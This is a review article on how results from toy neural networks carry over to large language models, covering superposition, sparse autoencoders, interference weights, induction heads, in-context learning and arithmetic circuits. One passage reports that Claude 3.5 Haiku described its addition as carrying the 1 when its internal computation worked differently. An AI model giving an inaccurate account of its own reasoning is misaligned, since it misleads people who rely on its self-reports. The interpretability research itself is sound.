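Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of the features. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. Importance is the weight on a feature's error in the training loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A network should therefore neglect unimportant features first.

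Without ReLU, a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, so it learns the most important ones and ignores the rest. ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference, so two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. They then interfere with each other only when both are present, which is rare if the features are sparse.

### Five features in two dimensions

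The smallest case that shows the whole pattern has five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

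Some arithmetic explains this order. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If one feature is present with strength 1, the model outputs 1 for that feature and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and ReLU sets the remaining two outputs to zero. The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19.

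The table extends this calculation to several features at once. It assumes all five features are equally important, every feature present has strength 1, and the bias is zero. Each figure is the total squared error, averaged over the possible combinations of present features.

| Arrangement | One present | Two present | All five present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three ignored | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3 |
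| Two pairs of opposites, one ignored | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0.19 | 0.94 | 5 |

Dedicated dimensions are best when all the features are present at once, because overlapping directions then cancel out. Pairs are best when two features are present, and the pentagon is slightly better than the others when only one is. Training also gives the pentagon a slight negative bias, which removes some of the leftover 0.31.

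The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each present with probability *p*. It can use the dimension for one feature and always output the other's average strength, or it can represent the two as opposite directions. If the features are equally important and their strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4 with a dedicated dimension and *p*²/3 with a shared one. Sharing gives a lower error when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If one feature is only a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16%.

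Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries of this kind, which they compared to the phase changes between ice, water and steam. But Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, repeated the experiment and found that the boundaries looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Most current language models use a smoother function, so we shouldn't expect the same boundaries in them.

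Larger toy networks produced more elaborate shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups, each with a few dimensions to itself. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In a pentagon, this is 1 divided by 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), which comes to 2/5, as it should when five features share two dimensions. Others had a share of 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) or 3/4 (tetrahedra), with few in between.

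### What the researchers expected of real models

The toy model showed that networks can store overlapping features, but this would be of limited use to a model that could not also calculate with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were sparse enough, individual neurons helped compute several of them at once, and the outputs were still approximately correct.

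The researchers then compared the toy models with earlier observations of larger networks. Like many real networks, the toy models had some neurons with one clear meaning and others that responded to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, these mixed neurons are more common in later layers. In the toy models, rarer features are more likely to share neurons. That would explain the pattern, because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are presumably rarer than simple edges. These observations fit superposition, but researchers already knew about them, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

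Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably transfer beyond the toy model, as would the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps they saw during training, and thought there was a good chance that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

### From artificial data to Claude

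If a language model stores sparse features in overlapping directions, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions might recover them. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried this on artificial activations made from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. A simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered nearly all the features, according to their interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reproduce the activations well using the wrong features.

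The results were much less clear for a six-layer language model. On artificial data, SAEs of different sizes had found the same features, and those with far too many entries had left some unused. On the language model, SAEs of different sizes often found different features, and even the largest used all its entries. Conjecture suggested that the model might contain over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. One of the researchers later regretted giving this number because people read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

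Anthropic had more success in October 2023 with a one-layer transformer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on eight billion sets of activations from a layer with 512 neurons. They concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 features, many of which had recognisable meanings. One responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One neuron in the same layer, by contrast, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

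The features also recurred when the researchers trained the transformer again from a different random starting point. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the second model, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So SAE features depend less on the particular training run than neurons do, at least between models with the same design and data.

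In May 2024, less than two years after work on the toy model had suggested the method, Anthropic used it to find meaningful features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. The SAEs had up to about 34 million features, and strengthening one for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Other explanations for the same features

This success supports the idea that language models have meaningful directions, which often don't line up with neurons. It is weaker evidence for superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer had ten neurons and ten features at right angles to one another, but no feature lined up with a neuron. Every neuron could respond to several features without any superposition, and an SAE might still find all ten.

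The number of features in an SAE cannot establish how many features the model has, because the researcher chooses it. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer. The smallest had one feature for base64, which split into three in the SAE with 4,096. One of these responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. If features keep splitting, there may be no definite number of them.

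Neurons can have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier study showed that noise, or training that favours sparse activity, can cause this incidentally. SAEs can also look successful when there is little to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality scores for randomly initialized and trained transformers.

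The clearest failure of a prediction from toy models came from Anthropic's own attempt to remove superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected that researchers could build models without superposition, with some loss in performance, and that each neuron would then represent one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron at a time could be active. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings.

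They explained why with an even smaller example. It has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly when that feature is present but otherwise can only narrow the next token down to three. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the features, the network can always narrow the next token down to two, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

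The 2022 toy models did not show this because they were trained to minimise squared error, while language models learn to assign high probability to the correct next token. Under squared error, a neuron with one meaning can do as well as a neuron with two, or better. Researchers had to train a language model to learn that this technical choice mattered, though it had been reasonable to expect that it would not.

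### Superposition and the width of a model

SAEs are a tool inspired by superposition, but other researchers have tested its consequences more directly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used superposition to predict how a model's loss falls as its width (the number of dimensions in its vectors) increases. They modified the 2022 toy model to make some features more common than others, and added a way to adjust the amount of superposition without changing the data.

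With little superposition, the loss came mostly from features the network ignored, so it depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. When many directions are spread through *m* dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*. The loss therefore fell in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

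The researchers then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, represented by the vector the model uses to compute that token's final score. The models have vocabularies of more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Their average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, as in the toy model.

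Liu and colleagues also fitted the models' losses with the formula

L = C/*m*ᵅ + constant,

where the constant covers whatever width cannot improve, such as the unpredictability of language. The toy model predicts that α is 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore reduce the part of the loss that depends on it by about 47%, where the toy predicts 50%. They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on the Chinchilla models.

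It is impressive that such a simple network came this close to a number measured on models with billions of parameters. But the result on overlaps is weaker than it looks, because vectors in random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The result shows that the models spread out their token vectors, which almost any reasonable theory would predict.

The exponent is better evidence, since theories without strong superposition often predict other values that depend on the data. However, Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts 1/*m*, in which many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Their own explanation also leaves out most of the transformer. Wider models usually have more layers too, and the prediction holds only if the loss from processing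 in those layers falls at a similar rate.

Elhage and colleagues asked whether superposition would disappear in large enough models. The results from Liu and colleagues show no sign of this up to 70 billion parameters. But the team expects the number of layers to matter more beyond that size, so its formula may be a poor guide to frontier models.

### How language models arrange their features

In the toy model, most features interfered little with each other. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at Anthropic, expected much the same of real models. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he reasoned that the best strategy is to put features as far apart as possible to minimize interference. If so, resolving superposition would reveal relationships between features that their directions had hidden.

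Five months later, Bricken and colleagues found that related features lay close together. For example, features for Arabic script formed one cluster and features for base64 another. They concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the toy model.

Their explanation is that related features often call for similar predictions. A model might have separate features for full stops in several kinds of text, and all these features would make a space and a capital letter more likely. Confusing two of them does little harm, and giving them similar directions lets the model reuse the same effect. The toy model had to recover each feature separately, so any confusion counted as an error.

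The toy model had already shown part of this. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features appear together, the network put them at right angles if it had room. With less room it put them side by side, and with less still it merged them into one. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. But the features in these experiments were related only by when they appeared. Bricken and colleagues think the theory is missing relationships based on what the network should do in response to features.

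Some features in language models may form a curve rather than separate directions. In October 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text by position along a curve, with similar lengths close together. An SAE can split this curve into features that each cover a range of lengths, but a list of those features would obscure the fact that they all represent one quantity, line length. The 2022 toy model would not have produced a curve, because its features were unrelated to one another.

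Elhage and colleagues were right to trust the geometry least. Their confidence in superposition itself has held up better, so in this case they had a fair idea of which of the toy model's results would transfer to language models.

### Interference weights

Superposition affects connections as well as features. One feature influences another through directions that many features share, so it also influences, to some extent, features that overlap with the intended one. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. They are a problem for anyone who wants to read a model's connections like lines of a program.

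*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) showed that the 2022 network already contained interference weights. The network's task is to copy each feature, so ideally every feature would connect only to itself. In the pentagon, each feature also has interference weights of 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two features.

The researchers trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, then removed each connection in turn. They counted a connection as useful if removing it raised the loss, and as interference otherwise. They also trained a second network from a different starting point. The useful connections were positive in both networks, while the interference differed at random between them.

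Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. The Arabic features in their two transformers responded to nearly the same text (correlation 0.91), but their effects on the output were only weakly correlated (0.23). Both features promoted Arabic tokens, while their effects on thousands of other tokens differed, mostly by small amounts.

This match is only modest evidence, because Olah and colleagues designed the toy model to produce it. They stopped training early because that improved the match. They also built a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which interference weights could be as large as useful ones, but suitable settings were tricky to choose. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

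Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested the toy result on a real language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, then replaced its MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what an MLP does. Next, they calculated the strength of every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. These connections are called virtual weights because they result from multiplying the model's parameters together and are not stored separately. There were about 331 million, more than 100 for each original parameter.

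The researchers used two measures of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes the model worse. Helpfulness is the better test for interference but takes far more computation, so they measured it only for samples of weights.

For example, the model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces, and the correct continuation after "IN" is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it has very little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by effectiveness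 instead of strength, "E" rose to second place, behind the more common "T".

They then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them increased the loss by 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% increased the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by strength instead of effectiveness increased the loss much more.

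Not all of this is evidence for superposition. Researchers have long known that they can remove most of the parameters from many ordinary networks with little loss of accuracy. The connection to "utions" is stronger evidence, because making it strong would not help the model if training could adjust that connection separately. Some doubt remains even here, since the model was trained on only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

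The study also disappointed anyone who hoped to read the model like a program. Removing 85% of the virtual weights still left about 50 million, 17 times the model's original number of parameters. In a random sample of the full set, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, if only slightly. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would leave many fewer. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model would look simpler if described in other terms, such as parts of speech.

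### Tests that are still missing in large models

The strongest results in large language models concern tokens, the only features researchers can list in advance. Nobody can count the concepts a large model represents, such as honesty or the suspicion that a user is lying, to check whether they outnumber the model's dimensions, so researchers can only infer superposition among them from indirect evidence.

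There is even less evidence about interference weights. Anthropic found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. It suggested that these weights were interference, but did not show that any of them made the model worse. The measurements from the one-layer model are impractical to repeat in full on a frontier model, because ten million features in each of two layers would have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

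Nobody knows whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think they probably can, because training did not select these weights for a purpose, but they are not fully convinced. An attacker could still exploit these weights. In the 2022 toy model, small input changes designed to mislead the network became more than three times as damaging once superposition had formed.

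| Prediction from toy models | Test in language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models represent more features than they have dimensions | Token vectors in models of up to 70 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) | Supported for tokens; only indirect evidence for other concepts |
| SAEs can recover the features | A one-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues), then Claude 3 Sonnet | Many meaningful features, but no list of true ones to check them against |
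| Without superposition, each neuron has one meaning | Networks with one active neuron at a time (Bricken and colleagues) | Failed |
| Unrelated features spread out into regular shapes | Directions of SAE features in a one-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | Related features cluster; the regular shapes remain unconfirmed |
| With strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to 1/width | Four families of language models (Liu and colleagues) | Close, with an exponent of 0.91 instead of 1; other explanations are possible |
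| Shared dimensions create useless or harmful connections | A one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (Turner and colleagues) | Found there; only suggestive evidence in a production model |

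## Other mechanisms found in small models, and what large models showed

Superposition is a claim about how networks store features. Researchers have also used toy models to form hypotheses about how networks compute with features, and have looked for several of these mechanisms in language models. Some were present but contributed less to the computation than researchers had expected from the toy models.

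### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. (Tokens are often shorter than words, but the idea is the same.) An attention head selects earlier tokens by comparing the current token with the contents of their vectors. At first, the vector for "Dursley" doesn't show that "Mrs" came before it, so a single head can't identify "Dursley" as the token to copy.

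The two-layer attention-only model that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed in 2021 solves this with two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the one after it, so the vector for "Dursley" records that it follows "Mrs". In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" uses that record to find "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

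*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. The paper measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

The researchers studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. The measure did not rise this way in one-layer models, which cannot form the pair of heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that attention could match on the previous token directly, the rise also occurred in one-layer models,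 and it came earlier in deeper ones.

The best evidence came from removing heads. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat this on their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
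| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" labelled the step from small models to large ones "analogy". It argued that the measurements looked alike at every size, and that a change in mechanism would be surprising if none of them showed it. It called one alternative the most compelling. Larger models have more heads, and other combinations of heads might form at the same time as the induction heads and together contribute more to in-context learning.

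In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When researchers take such an output from a prompt with examples and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful ones, the model can often still do the task.

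Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but they behave somewhat alike, which could have misled earlier researchers. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this hurt performance on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads hurt performance badly, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so results from that model alone would not have shown which kind mattered more in the larger ones.

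The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Olsson and colleagues had admitted that the measure did not isolate particular behaviours. Their claim holds up fairly well for predicting later text, but not for learning a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

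Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this kind of dependence by training a one-billion-parameter model. To weaken the training signal for copying, they excluded from the loss the tokens that the model could have predicted by induction, about 32% of the total.

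The altered model was far worse at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever showed strong induction behaviour, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. It still learned tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". On 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Function-vector heads also developed as usual. So a model doesn't seem to need many strong induction heads to form suddenly in order to learn these tasks, although weak ones remained and may have helped.

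Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on how models predict artificial token sequences, reports that removing induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

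The importance of induction heads also depends on how researchers build a model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary three-billion-parameter transformer with two variants trained on the same data. They grew one from a shallower network by duplicating layers, and the other runs some of its layers twice. Both variants depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, both for learning from examples and for predicting later text. Most of the grown model's strong induction heads descended from heads that already performed induction in the shallower network.

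Large models do contain induction heads, much as the toy model suggested, although these can work differently from the toy model's. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use position. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its location, and the induction head attends to the next position.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

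In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed a more ambitious theory of in-context learning. Gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, makes small corrections to its parameters. They proposed that a transformer can do something equivalent while it reads a prompt. In their account, the transformer's own parameters stay fixed, but its activations behave as if it were training a small model on the examples in the prompt.

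They began with linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers related by y = wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x when the prompt doesn't give w. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. Here w is 2, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent might start with w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, one step changes w to 0.3 times the average of xy, which is 0.3 × (2 + 8)/2 = 1.5. The prediction for 3 is then 4.5, which is much closer to 6 than the initial prediction of 0.

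Attention can reach the same number without ever calculating w. It compares the new input with each earlier one by multiplying them, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these as weights on the earlier outputs, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4, or 30. Scaling by 0.3/2 gives 4.5 again. In general, both calculations produce

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where η is the learning rate and N is the number of examples. Each further layer can carry out another step. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

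The construction shows only that a transformer could work this way. But von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten-number inputs. It learned essentially the same weights as their construction, except for their scale, and its errors grew as gradient descent's did when the inputs were larger than those in training. Networks with several layers beat ordinary gradient descent and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was worse with softmax.

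In one experiment, the researchers presented each x and y as separate tokens, as they would be in text. A two-layer network appeared to merge each pair in its first layer and then take one gradient step in its second. A previous-token head does something similar to this merging, so the two theories of in-context learning partly overlap.

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only a limited part of the process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for evidence in LLaMA-7B, Meta's language model. They argued that showing a transformer can simulate gradient descent is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining makes it do so. The small networks had trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test,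 which is not how anyone trains a language model.

Their objection about weights is less convincing. Copying the construction directly into LLaMA would require over 99.99% of the entries in two kinds of attention matrix to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse than that. However, von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match. A language model could presumably do the same calculation in a few directions of a much larger space, and its matrices would not look sparse.

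Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions. The researchers confirmed this for LLaMA by giving it eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. This rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, though a model might still do something close to it that gives some positions more weight.

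Finally, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples and found that the two changed LLaMA's outputs in different ways. This is a reasonable test of the broad claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but a weaker test of the toy-model hypothesis, which concerns a small model hidden in the activations. They also tried fine-tuning only parts of LLaMA, but had to choose the parts by intuition. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

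In a later paper, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch and colleagues found that measures which had seemed to show a similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent gave comparable scores to untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. They got a better match by adapting gradient descent to the way information flows through a transformer's layers.

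Theorists have meanwhile shown more of what transformers can do. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), they can carry out several standard statistical methods, and a simplified transformer trained on regression provably learns linear functions in context. These results don't show what a language model does when given examples of translation. Von Oswald is also an author of the study by Kapl and colleagues, which says that transformers learn gradient-descent-like computation in restricted regression settings. For language models, such computation remains only a possible explanation of in-context learning.

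### Modular addition

The rotations in Nanda and colleagues' addition network are easier to follow with a modulus of 10 instead of 113. If the digits 0 to 9 are placed around a circle, 36° apart, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 540°, or one full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, which is the remainder when 7 + 8 is divided by 10.

A network has no direct way to add angles. It stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities such as

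cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer scores 1.

Modulo 113, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart if they go round the circle once, so an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. This is why the network uses several frequencies. If the numbers go round 20 times, that wrong answer is 64° away and scores 0.44. A different wrong answer is then close to the right one, but it scores much lower at the first frequency, so only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

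*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that small networks can also solve the problem without adding angles. The paper called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers' positions. For 7 and 8 the midpoint lies at 270°, and for 6 and 9 it lies at the same angle but closer to the centre. For 2 and 3 it lies on the opposite side, at 90°. All three pairs have sums that end in 5, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on and ignore which side of the centre it is on.

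The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The numbers 0 and 5 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't identify the sum. The network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs. Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and how freely its attention could vary. McCracken and colleagues later described both as versions of one more abstract procedure, but even small transformers don't all learn the exact Clock.

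In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a language model uses something like circles even for ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap round and the reason to use circles is less obvious. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add and found features that repeat at regular intervals as numbers increase. The MLPs mainly used slowly changing features to estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly used rapidly changing ones to work out remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even.

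When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of model from scratch on addition alone, it used only the slowly changing features and was less accurate. Initializing it with number representations from a pretrained model restored the accuracy. So training on addition was not enough to produce the full mechanism. The toy networks learned circles because of the modulus, while language models learned them because of something about pretraining on text. A small network trained on ordinary addition could easily have led researchers to expect that language models would not use circles for remainders.

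Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came closest to finding the toy algorithm itself. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have roughly six to eight billion parameters. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal notation, whereas the toy networks learned different frequencies from one training run to the next.

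The researchers replaced activations with points from the fitted helix and found that the helix was causally important for addition. They proposed that the models use the Clock, turning the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. But they could not isolate how the MLPs perform this step, which distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. There is good evidence that the toy model's way of representing numbers carried over to the large models, but the evidence that they use its algorithm is more indirect.

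*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes addition in different terms. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92. Another path uses features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

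This fits what Zhou and colleagues found, that one part of the model handles size and another handles remainders. But Claude's method looks more like a table of memorised digit sums than like rotation. The difference may come partly from how the study was done, because a tool designed to find separate features would tend to split a circle of ten digits into ten features. A real lookup table would produce the same ten features, so the study does not settle whether Claude uses rotation.

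### Predicting which architecture works better

*Physics of Language Models* trains small networks on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of several facts. An earlier part of the project compared designs using networks with under 100 million parameters. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested the resulting predictions at a much larger scale, in 64 training runs on real text with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens. An eight-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000.

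The main design tested was the Canon layer, which adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. Other predictions were about linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. The simplest of these is gated linear attention. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 update their memories in more complex ways.

| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | Result in the large runs |
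|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Held in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Held on the average of standard benchmarks |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba2 least | Held on the whole |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Held |
| Linear models are slower to learn reasoning in several steps | Could not be tested, because nearly all models were close to chance |

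At eight billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers matched the final score of a transformer without them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on about 30% fewer tokens. Among the linear models, Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by at most 1.1 percentage points without Canon layers, and the two were within 0.3 points of each other when both had Canon layers.

In the retrieval test, the models read five people's birth years mixed with unrelated text and had to repeat one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best of the eight-billion-parameter linear models was right 68% of the time, while transformers of that size stayed above 97%.

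Almost all the models did poorly on a question that required one more step. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of those years. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Only the eight-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Comparing architectures at this level would show little about which learns the skill faster.

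An earlier experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens found no clear benefit from Canon layers. The benefit appeared with better data and at least ten times as many tokens, so the earlier result did not mean that the synthetic finding failed to transfer. Allen-Zhu argues that the small synthetic tasks were the more sensitive way to compare architectures.

That conclusion is fair for Canon layers because a better experiment found the effect, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. If a positive result in a large model counts in favour of the synthetic tasks, and a null result shows only that the large experiment was too weak, no result can count against the tasks. The prediction about multi-step reasoning is therefore still untested.

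Allen-Zhu also designed the Canon layers, the synthetic tasks and the large test, but the comparison seems to have been careful. The baseline, an ordinary eight-billion-parameter transformer, scored 2.5 points above one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, so the Canon layers did not win because the baseline was poorly trained.

These predictions are about which architecture will learn better, and the large runs measured only scores and losses, so the study cannot show whether the small and large models learned the same mechanisms. Induction may explain part of the benefit of Canon layers. A Canon layer can copy each token into the next, as a previous-token head does, and a similar change let one-layer models improve in the experiments of Olsson and colleagues. But Allen-Zhu reports that in the synthetic reasoning tasks, Canon layers at the start of the network gave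 only a small fraction of the benefit, and most of it came from those in later layers, where their role is less obvious.

### What carries over

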